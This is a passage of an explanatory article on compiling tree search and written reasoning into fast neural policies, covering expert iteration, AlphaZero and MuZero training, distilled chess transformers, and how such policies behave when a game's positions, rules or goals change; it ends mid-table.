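# Distilling search and explicit reasoning into fast policies

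## What does it mean to compile search or reasoning into a policy?

Compiling search or reasoning into a policy means keeping the answers of a slow procedure while dropping most of its work. A chess program searches by working out where thousands of continuations lead before it moves. A language model does something looser but related when it writes out several paragraphs of reasoning before it answers. The usual way to compile such a procedure is to run it many times, record its choices, and train a neural network on the record until the network gives the same answers immediately. The term comes from programming, where a compiler translates a program once so that a machine can run it quickly afterwards.

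A *policy* is a rule that maps a situation to an action, or to probabilities over the possible actions. Here the rule is usually a neural network. A *planner* computes the consequences of possible actions and scores them against an *objective*, such as winning the game. In board games the planner is usually a *tree search*, a program that explores possible sequences of moves from the present position. A planner chooses an action because it leads to an outcome that scores well on the objective, and this reason is the action's *instrumental justification*. A policy can choose an action without this justification. The network takes in the situation, runs once from input to output (a *forward pass*), and outputs probabilities over actions.

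A language model produces each token, a word or piece of a word, in one forward pass, but it can write down intermediate steps that become input to later passes. These steps are called the *chain of thought*. They can form a plan, but often they are only a derivation, such as a multiplication done digit by digit, which justifies an answer without showing that any action serves a goal.

*Distillation* means training one model to reproduce the outputs of a teacher, which can be another model or a slower procedure. When the teacher is a planner, or a model that reasons in writing, the result is a *compiled policy*. The name "distillation" comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, which aimed to transfer what a large network had learned to a small one. On a standard test of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors and a smaller one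 trained in the ordinary way made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the probabilities the large one gave to every digit. The probabilities of the wrong digits helped because they contain extra information, such as whether a particular 2 looks more like a 3 or a 7.

Hinton and colleagues suggest thinking of a network's knowledge as "a learned mapping from input vectors to output vectors", regardless of what produces the mapping. This view is natural for recognising digits, but for a planner it leaves out whether the system computes where its actions lead. Two systems can agree on every input tried so far even if only one of them does this, and they may disagree on the next input.

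### Why anyone does it

The most obvious reason to compile search into a policy is speed. In *Deep Learning for Real-Time Atari Game Play Using Offline Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2014), Guo, Singh and colleagues wanted a program that could play Atari games in real time, at 60 frames a second. Their tree-search planner played well but took seconds to choose each action. So they had it play each game 800 times, which took a few days per game on a multicore computer, and trained a network on its choices. The network chose an action in about a ten-thousandth of a second. It also needed only the screen, whereas the planner used the emulator's internal state, so a compiled policy can run in places where its planner can't. The networks played worse than the planner, however. In Breakout, the best of them averaged 215 points against the planner's 406, although the leading network trained without a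 planner had scored only 168.

A fast policy also costs less to run. A developer trains a model once and may then run it for a very large number of users, so it can make sense to spend heavily on a slow teacher and serve the fast student.

Another motive for distilling search is that it supplies better training targets. A network that learns only from wins and losses has to discover good moves as well as remember them. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) separated these tasks by using a tree search to find strong moves in individual positions and a network to generalise them to positions the search never examined. This works only if the search is better than the network that guides it. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, which introduced the Go program AlphaGo Zero, that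 the search usually chooses much stronger moves than the network alone. The network can therefore learn by imitating play better than its own, even where no human expert is available.

Finally, some tasks seem impossible to learn through direct training. A language model that sees only multiplication problems and their answers may never learn to multiply large numbers, but it can learn from worked solutions, and the trainer can then gradually remove the intermediate steps. In such cases, the slow procedure is a temporary stage in teaching the network a skill it would not otherwise have learned.

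### From checkers to reasoning models

The idea predates modern neural networks. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) described a program that could learn in 8 or 10 hours of machine time to play better than the person who wrote it. The program looked some moves ahead, scored the positions it reached with a weighted sum of features, and worked backwards from those scores, assuming the opponent would always choose the reply worst for the machine. Samuel added two ways to reuse the results of this search.

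In one of Samuel's methods, the program stored positions with the scores from its search. Suppose it always looks three moves ahead. If a position at the end of that search is already stored, its score reflects three further moves, so the program has in effect looked six moves ahead while searching only three. With some 53,000 stored positions, it played like a rather better than average novice. The other method adjusted the weights so that the current position's score moved closer to its look-ahead score. Samuel observed that a perfect version would be equivalent to looking ahead to the end of the game every time. Both methods compiled the evaluation of positions and left the choice of moves to the search.

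In his checkers program, Samuel set by hand the sign of the term for having more pieces than the opponent, because it helped define the task. With the sign reversed, the program plays "give-away" checkers and tries to lose its pieces. The goal was set in one known place, so changing it there would change the results of the search. But scores already stored under the old sign would have stayed the same until the program recomputed them.

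AlphaGo Zero and, later in 2017, AlphaZero compiled the choice of moves as well. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe a loop in which a network guides a tree search, training moves the network towards the search's choices, and the improved network guides the next search. Anthony's group had arrived at the same scheme independently. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, extended it to chess and shogi, starting from the rules alone. AlphaZero still searches when it plays, but it uses the trained network to search selectively. In chess it examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, a conventional champion program, and it lost none of their 100 games.

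Reasoning models, language models trained to write at length before they answer, raise the same possibility for text. Every written step requires at least one more forward pass, so getting the answer without the steps would save computation. *Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *internalization* for Samuel's checkers, AlphaGo Zero and the removal of written reasoning, because in each case a network learns to carry out a procedure in far fewer steps than it used to. The paper's formal definition requires the same answers in less time but doesn't specify how the network produces them.

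### The key and the door

A small example shows why that matters. An agent stands in a room with an exit behind a door. Each step subtracts 1 from its reward, and reaching the exit adds the number shown on a wall display. The agent can also stay where it is, which leaves its reward unchanged. The trip to the exit takes 2 steps if the door is open and 6 if it is shut, because the agent then has to fetch a key first.

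During training the door is always shut and the display always shows 10. A planner compares a net gain of 10 − 6 = 4 with the 0 it would get by staying, and fetches the key. Now consider three policies that someone might obtain by training on the planner's choices, or simply on the score:

- The *calculating policy* works out what the exit is worth after the cost of getting there, and takes the best option.
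- The *door-checking policy* fetches the key whenever the door is shut, and otherwise walks straight to the exit.
- The *fixed policy* always fetches the key and then leaves.

All three fetch the key in training and net 4, so we can't use the training results to choose between them. Which one a real network comes to resemble depends on its architecture and how training happens to go.

Richer targets would not help here, though they can elsewhere. In another experiment, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the examples used to train the small network. After a single correction to its output for that digit, the network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s from the probabilities that the large network assigned to the other digits. A teacher's outputs can therefore carry knowledge about cases missing from the student's training examples, provided that the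 outputs vary in a way that reflects those cases. In the room, even the planner's full scores are always 4 for fetching the key and 0 for staying.

The differences appear when someone opens the door and leaves the payoff at 10, or when the door stays shut and the display shows 0.

| Policy | Training: door shut, exit pays 10 | Door open, exit pays 10 | Door shut, exit pays 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating | 4 | 8 | 0 |
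| Door-checking | 4 | 8 | −6 |
| Fixed | 4 | 4 | −6 |

With the door open, the calculating and door-checking policies go straight to the exit and score 10 − 2 = 8, while the fixed policy takes its detour and scores 4. With the display at 0, the calculating policy stays put, while the other two take 6 steps to reach an exit that gives no reward.

### Four things that may survive

"Does the planner's reason survive?" turns out to be several questions, and a compiled policy can pass on one and fail on another.

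The policy may keep the planner's behaviour in familiar cases. Testing this means giving the policy new situations of the kind it trained on and comparing its choices, or its score, with the planner's. All three policies pass. This is the usual measure of success in distillation and is the right one for many purposes, but in the room example it does not distinguish a policy that weighs downsides against benefits from one that does the same thing every time.

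A compiled policy may retain the conditions under which an action made sense. Fetching the key was sensible because the door was shut. One test for this is to open the door, which removes the need for the key but leaves the payoff unchanged. The fixed policy fails because it fetches the key anyway. The policy that checks the door passes, and an observer who saw only this test might well conclude that it acts in order to collect the payoff.

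After distillation, the policy may still depend on the end, so that it stops taking the action when the result is no longer worth having. The test for this changes the payoff and leaves the means alone. Zero is the simplest setting, but a policy could pass by treating it as a special signal to stop. A displayed payoff of 5 is a stronger test. Fetching the key would then net 5 − 6 = −1 and walking through an open door would net 5 − 2 = 3, so a policy that depends on the end as the planner does stays put when the door is shut and leaves when it is open.

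The network may fail the payoff test, fetching the key even at a payoff of 0, only because it doesn't know what the display means. The display showed 10 throughout training, so the network had no chance to learn this. One remedy is to train it on another task in which the displayed amount varies, confirm that its behaviour there follows the display, and then put it back in the room. If it still fetches the key at 0, ignorance of the display is a much less likely explanation.

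The look-ahead may survive, in that the network may still represent future states and use them to choose the present action. Behaviour alone cannot show whether it does, because a table with one entry for each combination of door and display would match the calculating policy on every case described above without representing any future state. Researchers can instead look for activity inside the network that stands for a later state, such as the door standing open once the agent has the key, and alter it while keeping the input the same. If the network now represents the key as failing to open the door, and the agent no longer goes for the key, then the represented future was helping to decide the action. Finding the activity without altering it is weaker evidence, because a network can carry information that does not affect its output.

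A network can also look ahead without its choice of goal depending on the reward. For example, it could trace routes to the exit step by step and pick the shortest, but always head for the exit regardless of the reward there. It would score 4 in training, 8 with the door open and −6 with the display at 0. The door-checking policy gets exactly the same scores, even though it only reacts to the door and doesn't plan a route.

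## How does expert iteration train a network on tree search?

In *expert iteration*, a policy trained on a planner's choices then helps the planner search, so each round of training produces a better planner for the next round to learn from. In the room with the key, by contrast, the planner gained nothing from the policies trained on its choices. Anthony and colleagues coined the name "expert iteration", and call the tree search the *expert* and the network the *apprentice*.

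### One round of the loop

A round starts from whatever network is available, even one that plays at random.

1. The apprentice plays games against itself, and the program sets aside positions from them.
2. The expert searches from each of these positions, using the apprentice's move probabilities to concentrate on plausible moves.
3. The program stores each position together with the search's preferences among the moves.
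4. A new apprentice trains on these pairs until its move probabilities come close to the stored preferences.
5. The new apprentice replaces the old one inside the search. This makes the expert stronger, although nobody has changed the search algorithm.

The positions come from the apprentice's own games because these games produce positions like the ones it will have to play. Progress in each round is limited by how much better the expert is than the apprentice, and depends on how much of that gap the new apprentice closes.

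Anthony and colleagues tested the method on Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells. One player tries to connect the north and south edges, and the other the west and east edges. On their 9×9 board, the basic expert ran 10,000 simulated games before each move and played the move it had tried most often.

Anthony's group first compared two targets for the apprentice to copy. One was the expert's chosen move, like the planner's chosen action that Guo's group had used to train its Atari networks. The other was the share of the search's 10,000 simulations given to each move. After training on 100,000 positions, the two networks were about equally bad at predicting the expert's move, with error rates of 47.0% and 47.7%. But the network trained on shares played better by about 50 Elo points, which corresponds to winning 57% of games. When two moves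 are almost equally good, the search divides its simulations between them, so a network trained on the shares is penalized only slightly for confusing them. Training can then focus on accuracy in positions where a mistake would do more harm.

Adding the trained network to the search helped far more than extra computing time did. The guided search won 97% of its games against the plain search. Using the network halved the search's speed, but doubling the plain search's simulations raised its win rate against the original plain search to only 56%.

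Over five runs of each method from the same starting network, the full expert iteration loop reached stronger play sooner than REINFORCE, which adjusts a network directly according to the results of its games. A longer run produced a searching player that won 75.3% of games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, when both used 10,000 iterations per move. It still won 59.3% when MoHex used 100,000. A stronger version of MoHex existed but was not available to test. Late apprentices, playing without search, also comfortably beat the searching experts that had taught early apprentices.

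### The search in AlphaZero

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero use the same loop with a different search. Their network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a *value*, which is a forecast of the game's result. The program builds its search tree through repeated simulations, each with three stages.

*Selection* starts at the current position and follows moves already in the tree. At each position *s* the program takes the move *a* with the highest total under a rule called PUCT:

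Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

- Q(s,a) is the average evaluation of the positions that earlier simulations reached after playing *a*.
- P(s,a) is the prior, the probability that the network gives to *a* before any search.
- N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried *a* in this position, and N(s) is the sum of these counts over all moves.
- c is a constant that sets how much the prior matters compared with Q.

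The term after the plus sign is a bonus for moves that have a high prior but few visits. It shrinks each time the search tries a move, so further visits depend increasingly on the move's Q.

*Expansion* happens when the simulation reaches a position outside the tree. The program adds the position, runs the network on it once, and stores the resulting priors. If the game has ended there, the program uses the real result instead of the network's value. *Backup* then adds 1 to the visit count of every move on the path to that position and uses the evaluation to update each move's average Q.

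AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. When the search stops, the proportions of visits at the current position become the policy's training target, written π. The program picks its move according to π and plays on to the end, where the rules give a result *z* of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. For every position in the game it stores π and *z*, with *z* seen from the side of the player to move. Silver and colleagues train AlphaZero's network by reducing a single loss:

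(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

The squared term penalises the gap between the forecast *v* and the result *z*. The sum is the policy loss, which falls as the network's probabilities *p* approach the visit proportions. The last term penalises large weights θ, and *k* sets the strength of that penalty. AlphaGo Zero used a new network for self-play only if it won 55% of its games against the best one so far. AlphaZero dropped this test and always played with the latest weights.

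### One update worked by hand

Suppose the network gives moves A, B and C priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The search then makes 100 visits and tries A 20 times, B 10 times and C 70 times, so the target is 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. The policy loss is the *cross-entropy* between the target and the priors. Using natural logarithms, it comes to

0.2 × 0.511 + 0.1 × 1.204 + 0.7 × 2.303 = 1.83.

Move C accounts for 1.61 of this, because the network gave a probability of only 0.1 to the move that received most of the visits. The loss cannot fall to zero, because the target is spread over three moves. Its minimum is 0.80, which it reaches when the network outputs exactly 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7.

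The network turns a raw score for each move into probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to each score is the network's probability minus the target, here 0.4 for A, 0.2 for B and −0.6 for C. Lowering the scores of A and B by 0.4 and 0.2, and raising C's by 0.6, changes the probabilities to 0.48, 0.30 and 0.22 and the loss to 1.33. A real update changes weights used for every position, so training on this position also affects the moves the network favours in others.

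We can also estimate the Q values from the visit counts. PUCT always picks the move with the highest total of Q and bonus, so in a long search the totals stay roughly level. If c is 1, the bonuses after these 100 visits are 0.29 for A, 0.27 for B and 0.01 for C. The Q of C must therefore be about 0.27 higher than that of A, while A and B must have almost equal Q values. Yet A received twice as many visits as B because its prior was twice as high, so the target mixes the search results with the network's prior probabilities.

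### Why the search usually improves the policy

Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, explain this mixture. They consider the problem of choosing move probabilities *y* that make the following quantity as large as possible:

Σ Q(a) y(a) − λ · KL(P, y)

The sum is the average value of a move drawn from *y*. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far *y* has moved from the prior P. It is 0 when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The number λ sets the size of the penalty for moving away from P. Grill and colleagues prove that each PUCT choice adds a visit to the move that increases the whole expression fastest. PUCT's visit proportions therefore approximately solve an optimization problem, although its designers did not derive it from one.

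The solution's average value is therefore at least as high as the prior's. The prior itself has no penalty, so its score equals its average value, and the best *y* must score at least that much even after its penalty is subtracted. In the worked example, if we set the Q of A to 0, the average value of a move rises from about 0.03 under the priors to 0.19 under the visit proportions.

The penalty weight λ falls roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of visits. With three moves and c at 1, it is about 0.10 after 100 visits and 0.01 after 10,000. The search therefore stays near the prior at first and relies mostly on its own evaluations after many visits. But those evaluations come largely from the value network, and if they are wrong, a policy that scores better under them may play worse.

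### When the search fails to improve it

Visit counts only roughly approximate the exact solution when there are few visits. If that solution stays fixed during the search, the error in any move's probability is at most (number of moves − 1) / (number of moves + visits). This bound is 0.02 for three moves and 100 visits, but 0.74 for 18 moves and 5 visits, which guarantees little. Grill and colleagues add that a strong move discovered late needs many more visits before the counts reflect it, and that a move the search never tries can't benefit from the search.

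They tested this on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man with MuZero, a successor of AlphaZero that learns a model of its environment. With 5 simulations per move, replacing the visit counts with the exact solution clearly improved learning, and most of the gain came from using it as the training target. With 50 simulations, changing the target made no noticeable difference.

*Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which search makes the policy worse even though every evaluation is correct. Three moves have values 0, 0 and 1, and the policy gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so a move drawn from the policy is worth 0.2 on average. A search limited to two visits examines the two most probable moves and plays the better one, but both are worth 0, so the expected value falls from 0.2 to 0.

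They fix this by choosing the candidates partly at random. The program adds random noise from a *Gumbel distribution* to the logarithm of each move's probability. Picking the move with the highest total is the same as drawing a move from the policy, and picking the highest few gives several different candidates. The search evaluates these candidates, and the program plays the one with the highest sum of noise, log-probability and a term that grows with its value. The move drawn from the policy is always among the candidates, and another can replace it only by having a higher value. So if the values are correct, the final choice is on average at least as good as a move drawn from the policy. In the example, the winning move is among the two candidates 49% of the time.

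Danihelka and colleagues also replace the visit counts as a training target. Their target raises the probability of visited moves with above-average values and lowers it for visited moves with below-average values. It treats an unvisited move as average, so the policy does not learn to avoid a move merely because the search did not reach it.

In 9×9 Go, MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while the Gumbel version learned with 2. Each result comes from two training runs. On the full 19×19 board with 400 simulations, where MuZero was already excellent, the Gumbel version matched or exceeded it. MuZero can sometimes learn without a guarantee, too. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) reports that it could learn Ms. Pac-Man from 6 simulations per move, fewer than the eight actions available.

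### MuZero searches without the rules

AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to work out the position after each move, list the legal moves, and recognise and score the end of a game. MuZero replaces all three with a model that it learns from play.

The model has three parts. The *representation function* turns an observation, such as a board or a screen, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The *dynamics function* takes a hidden state and a possible action, and produces the next hidden state and a predicted reward. The *prediction function* takes a hidden state and produces move probabilities and a value. The search works much as in AlphaZero, except that it moves between hidden states. MuZero checks the legality of moves only at the current position, since the network soon learns to give illegal moves very low probabilities.

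To train its model, MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play and runs the dynamics function for five steps, using the actions that were actually played. At each step it compares the predicted policy with the search's visit proportions, the predicted value with the later outcome, and the predicted reward with the actual reward. A hidden state need not correspond to an actual board. Schrittwieser and colleagues report that MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go.

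AlphaZero's search includes the code that scores finished games, so a simulation that reaches the end of a game receives the true result. MuZero's search uses only predicted rewards and values. If someone changed what counts as winning, AlphaZero's search would apply the new rule in any simulation that reached the end of a game, but a trained MuZero would keep planning for the old result until it had trained on the new one.

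### What the training target keeps

For each position, AlphaZero's training data consist of the proportion of search visits each move received and the result of the game. A search may have evaluated hundreds of positions, but Anthony and colleagues observe that in their own version, a vector of well under a kilobyte can summarise the resulting plan. The data leave out the search tree, the values of the moves and the opponent's replies that refuted the bad ones.

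Suppose C received its 70 visits because it wins a rook in three moves. In another position, C might receive 70 visits because A and B both allow checkmate. The targets are identical, although the reason for playing C is to win material in the first position and to avoid losing in the second. The network can't infer which reason applies from the data for a single position.

Targets from many positions give the network more information than a target from one. If C no longer wins the rook once a pawn has moved one square, the search will favor a different move, and the target will change. A network that fits both targets has to take the pawn's position into account. The training data therefore contain indirect evidence about the conditions that make a move good. How much the network learns about these conditions depends on which positions it is trained on and how it fits them.

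The policy loss does not include the result of the game. A move that the search favoured remains the target even if the player went on to lose. Results affect the policy indirectly. They train the value network, whose predictions affect the search, and the search's visit counts train the policy.

### Does the value network keep the objective?

The value network has to represent how good a position is overall, which the policy network can ignore. If every move wins in one position and every move loses in another, the search could still divide its visits the same way in both, because adding the same amount to every Q leaves the PUCT ranking unchanged. The policy network can then give the same probabilities in both positions, but the value network has to predict about 1 for the first and about −1 for the second.

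Expert iteration also works without a value network. Anthony and colleagues trained their first Hex networks on move preferences alone, and the search estimated who was winning by playing simulated games to the end. The apprentice still became a strong player. Later, adding an output for the chance of winning made the expert substantially better, which in turn led to a stronger apprentice.

However, the value network estimates how a game will end between players who play as the program does now, so its forecast doesn't fully specify the objective. If the aim became to lose, reversing the sign of the forecast would give the right score for games in which both sides still tried to win under the old rules, but it would be little use for predicting games in which both tried to lose.

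In AlphaGo Zero, the policy and value are two outputs of one network, so most of the computation serves both. Silver and colleagues compared this design with separate networks trained on the same games. Sharing a network made move prediction slightly less accurate, but it improved forecasts of game results and raised the program's playing strength by around 600 Elo. They attribute the gain mainly to a common representation that supports both uses. The policy can therefore use features that help forecast the winner, although training does not force it to.

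### Expert iteration on chains of thought

A language model can be trained in a similar loop. It writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the answers, and the model trains on the solutions with the correct answer. If the model solves a problem in one attempt out of four and its attempts are independent, at least one of eight attempts will succeed about 90% of the time. Sampling with checking is therefore more reliable than a single attempt, so it can serve as the expert in place of tree search. The checker replaces the rules that score a finished game. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers classical methods through reasoning models, includes such "verifier-based objectives" among the field's later additions.

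In this version, the training target keeps far more of the work than AlphaZero's does, because the model trains on the whole chain of thought. Training still leaves out failed attempts, as it leaves out refuted lines in chess, so a problem that the model never solves contributes nothing. A chain that reaches the correct answer can still contain faulty reasoning. For example, two arithmetic mistakes may cancel out, and a checker that tests only the answer will accept the chain.

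After this training, the model still writes out a chain of thought, which may be as long as before. If the training succeeds, the model no longer needs repeated sampling and can solve in one attempt a problem that used to take eight attempts and a check. In the terms of Tsilivis and colleagues, it has internalized the selection among chains but not the reasoning within each chain. To internalize the reasoning as well, a trainer has to use a target that keeps the answer and leaves out some or all of the steps.

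## How well does a search-free policy play, and what happens when the game changes?

A network trained on a chess engine's evaluations can beat strong human players without searching. It is still clearly weaker than the engine, and it loses much of its strength when the pieces start on unfamiliar squares.

### Copying Stockfish

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish 16 to evaluate every legal move in about 530 million positions from 10 million games on the chess site Lichess. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each move, estimating the chance of winning after it. This produced 15.3 billion scores and would have taken 8,864 days without parallel computing. The group then trained transformers, the kind of network used in most language models, each on one of three targets.

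- *Action value*: the network receives a position and a move, and predicts Stockfish's score for that move. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the highest score.
- *State value*: the network receives only a position and predicts its score. To play, the program uses the rules to work out the position after each legal move, and picks the one that is worst for the opponent.
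- *Behavioural cloning*: the network receives a position and learns to name Stockfish's best move.

"Search-free" here means that the program doesn't explore sequences of moves. Only behavioural cloning chooses a move in one forward pass. The action-value player needs about 30 passes per move, and the state-value player uses the rules to look one move ahead.

The choice of training target made a large difference. With 9-million-parameter networks trained on the same million games, the action-value player solved 83.3% of a set of chess puzzles, the state-value player 77.5% and the cloned policy 65.7%. Much of the action-value player's lead came from having about 30 times as many training examples. When all three trained on equal numbers of examples, the two value players were about level, but the cloned policy was still about 250 Elo points behind. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that training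 on only the best move discards too much information. Anthony and colleagues saw a similar but smaller effect in Hex.

For their main results, Ruoss and colleagues trained action-value networks of three sizes on the full data and entered them in a tournament with other chess programs, including Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design.

| Player | Tree search during play | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
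|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | No | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 136 million | No | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 270 million | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy network only | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

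The largest transformer solved almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero did with search. Memorization can't explain this result, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appear in the training data. Solving a puzzle means finding every move of the solution, but doing so doesn't show whether the network computes the later moves internally. Other researchers have studied that question in one of Leela's networks.

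The 270-million-parameter transformer finished 412 rating points below the Stockfish setting that had supplied its training data, a gap that corresponds to an expected score of about 9% against that setting. Search also helped players that already had a trained policy, with 400 simulations raising AlphaZero's rating by 693 points and Leela's by 566.

Better training can replace some of this search. Leela's value network, which scores the position after each legal move without looking further, had a rating of 2418, close to AlphaZero's 2470 with 400 simulations. The two programs differ in their networks and training data, so we can't tell from these ratings how much extra training would replace a given amount of search.

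### What the copy gets wrong

On Lichess, the largest transformer reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in blitz, a fast form of chess, when it played only humans, but only 2299 when it played bots. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap: humans tend to resign lost positions that bots play out, bots are better at punishing tactical mistakes, and the two groups rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable. Strong human players who reviewed the games found that most of the losses to bots came from a single tactical blunder.

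Some of the network's mistakes came from missing information. A chess game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but the network's input was only the current position, with no record of earlier ones. The program checked each move for an immediate third repetition and counted such a move as a draw. The network still couldn't plan ahead to avoid being forced into a draw by repetition.

It also had trouble finishing games that it was winning. When Stockfish found a forced checkmate, Ruoss and colleagues recorded only a 100% chance of winning, without the mating sequence or its length, so mate in three and mate in five had the same label. In one game, the 9-million-parameter player chose the longer mate over the shorter one. Nothing ensured that it would continue with that mate on the next move, so it could keep switching between winning plans without completing one.

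To fix this, the program checked whether the network's five best moves all had scores above 99%. If Stockfish also scored all five above 99%, the program played the one Stockfish ranked first. The player in the rating tests therefore sometimes relied on Stockfish's search when it was already winning.

### A cheaper policy that responds to conditions

Most of the transformer's computation is avoidable. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) trained a network on 500 million games that an AlphaZero-style program had played against itself with search. Their network learns a separate relation for each pair of squares. In a standard transformer, nearby items often influence each other most, but in chess a bishop can affect distant squares on its diagonals.

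Monroe and Chalmers' 243-million-parameter policy picks a move in a single forward pass. It reached 2347 Elo, compared with 2299 on the same scale for the largest transformer from Ruoss and colleagues, and used about a thirtieth of the computation. Monroe and Chalmers report that both models solved 93.5% of the puzzles, but Ruoss and colleagues report 95.4% for theirs.

They also describe a position that works like the door in the room with the key. Black can advance a pawn to trap a white rook, and the policy gives this move a probability of 37%, more than any other. When Monroe and Chalmers removed a white pawn so that the trap no longer worked, the probability of the pawn advance fell to 4.8% and a different move became the most probable. Removing the pawn also improved Black's material balance, so greater aggression when ahead would not explain the switch. This is only one position, chosen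 by the researchers, but it shows a compiled policy dropping a move when the reason for it has gone.

### How much does planning help during play?

In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) measured how much MuZero depends on search in training and in play. They tested it on eight tasks, including Atari games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, simulated robot control and 9×9 Go. On their scale, a random policy scores 0% and full MuZero 100%.

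- With only one step of look-ahead in training and no search during play, the median score was 46.7%.
- With full search used only to produce the policy's training targets, it was 68.5%.
- With full search used only to choose moves during training, it was 66.7%.
- With full search used for both, but still none during final play, it was 90.3%.

The agent kept most of the benefit of search when it played without it. During training, search had improved the agent's training targets and led it into more useful situations to learn from. Search during final play helped strongly only in Go and Acrobot, a task in which the agent has to swing up a jointed pendulum.

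Chess programs, by contrast, gained hundreds of Elo points from search. One mistake can decide a game between strong players, whereas an agent collecting points in an Atari game can often make a few and still score well. Hamrick and colleagues also think that many of the standard tasks they used may not require much planning.

More search sometimes made MuZero worse. With 625 simulations per move, its median score was 4.7 percentage points lower than with the usual number, possibly because errors in its learned model add up over long imagined sequences. Replacing the model with the real simulator raised the median by only about 2 points.

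To test whether planning matters more when the environment changes, the group trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a small version of Pac-Man and then moved them to new mazes. Searching with the learned model helped very little. Searching with the real simulator helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but their scores levelled off far below what an agent could reach by training on the new mazes. Even with a perfect simulator, the search used a learned policy to choose moves and a learned value function to evaluate the resulting states.

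### A simple game that self-play struggles to learn

A compiled policy can also fail without any change to the game. In Nim, two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

A short calculation gives perfect play. The player writes each heap size in binary and counts the 1s in each column. If every count is even, the player to move will lose against a perfect opponent. Otherwise, the player to move can win by making every count even.

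Heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 are 0001, 0011, 0101, 0111 and 1001 in binary. The first and last columns contain an odd number of 1s, one and five respectively. Removing the whole heap of 9 is the winning move because it leaves an even number in every column, with none in the first, two in the second, two in the third and four in the last.

The *parity* of a count is whether it is odd or even. Parity is difficult for neural networks to learn because knowing only part of the input doesn't help predict the answer. Someone who sees most of a chessboard can usually make a reasonable guess about who is ahead, but in Nim, a single hidden heap can make the visible ones useless for predicting the winner.

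Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. The value network identified the winning side about 90% of the time with five heaps, just over 60% with six, and close to 50% with seven, no better than guessing. With seven heaps, the policy's top-ranked move was hardly more likely to be right than a random one. The program's rating against its own earlier versions still rose for a while, so improvement in self-play does not guarantee that a network has learned the principle behind good moves.

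Search didn't always correct the policy network's errors. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven counters from the heap of 9. The policy network assigned a 97.4% probability to taking eight. After about 4.2 million simulations, the search had tried the winning move only about nine times. Leela can have similar blind spots in chess.

Zhou and Riis ran two more experiments to test whether parity was responsible. In the first, they replaced the networks with tables that stored a separate entry for each position. On five heaps, the policy table reached about 80% accuracy, roughly twice that of the policy network. The training loop could therefore produce useful targets, at least on a small board, but the network had trouble learning from them.

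Second, they changed the rules so that each heap belonged to one player. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time from your own heaps, and the network learned it within ten rounds of training. This control is less convincing because removing parity also made the game much easier. Always taking one counter is correct in every position, so the network needs almost no information about the heaps.

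Zhou and Riis experimented with one type of small network, and they do not rule out that some AlphaZero-style program could master Nim. Their networks also learned from self-play, where poor evaluations of positions lead to poor training targets. Ruoss and colleagues avoided that problem by using a strong engine as the teacher.

### New positions

A game can change in three ways. The positions can be unfamiliar while the rules and aim stay the same, the rules about which moves are allowed can change, or the aim can change.

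Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested a cloned policy on unfamiliar positions and on a game with a different aim. They trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to predict Stockfish's best move, using data from Ruoss and colleagues. Before training, they removed the 0.43% of positions that can arise only after a pawn has been promoted, such as those with three white queens or with two bishops of one side on squares of the same colour. The tests did not filter out illegal moves, so the network had to follow the rules by itself.

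One test used *Chess960*, in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order, with a few restrictions on where the kings and bishops can go. Black's arrangement mirrors White's, and there are 959 possible starting positions besides the usual one. A more extreme test gave White 2 to 4 rooks and 3 to 15 knights, and Black only a king.

| Positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | In Stockfish's top ten |
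|---|---|---|---|
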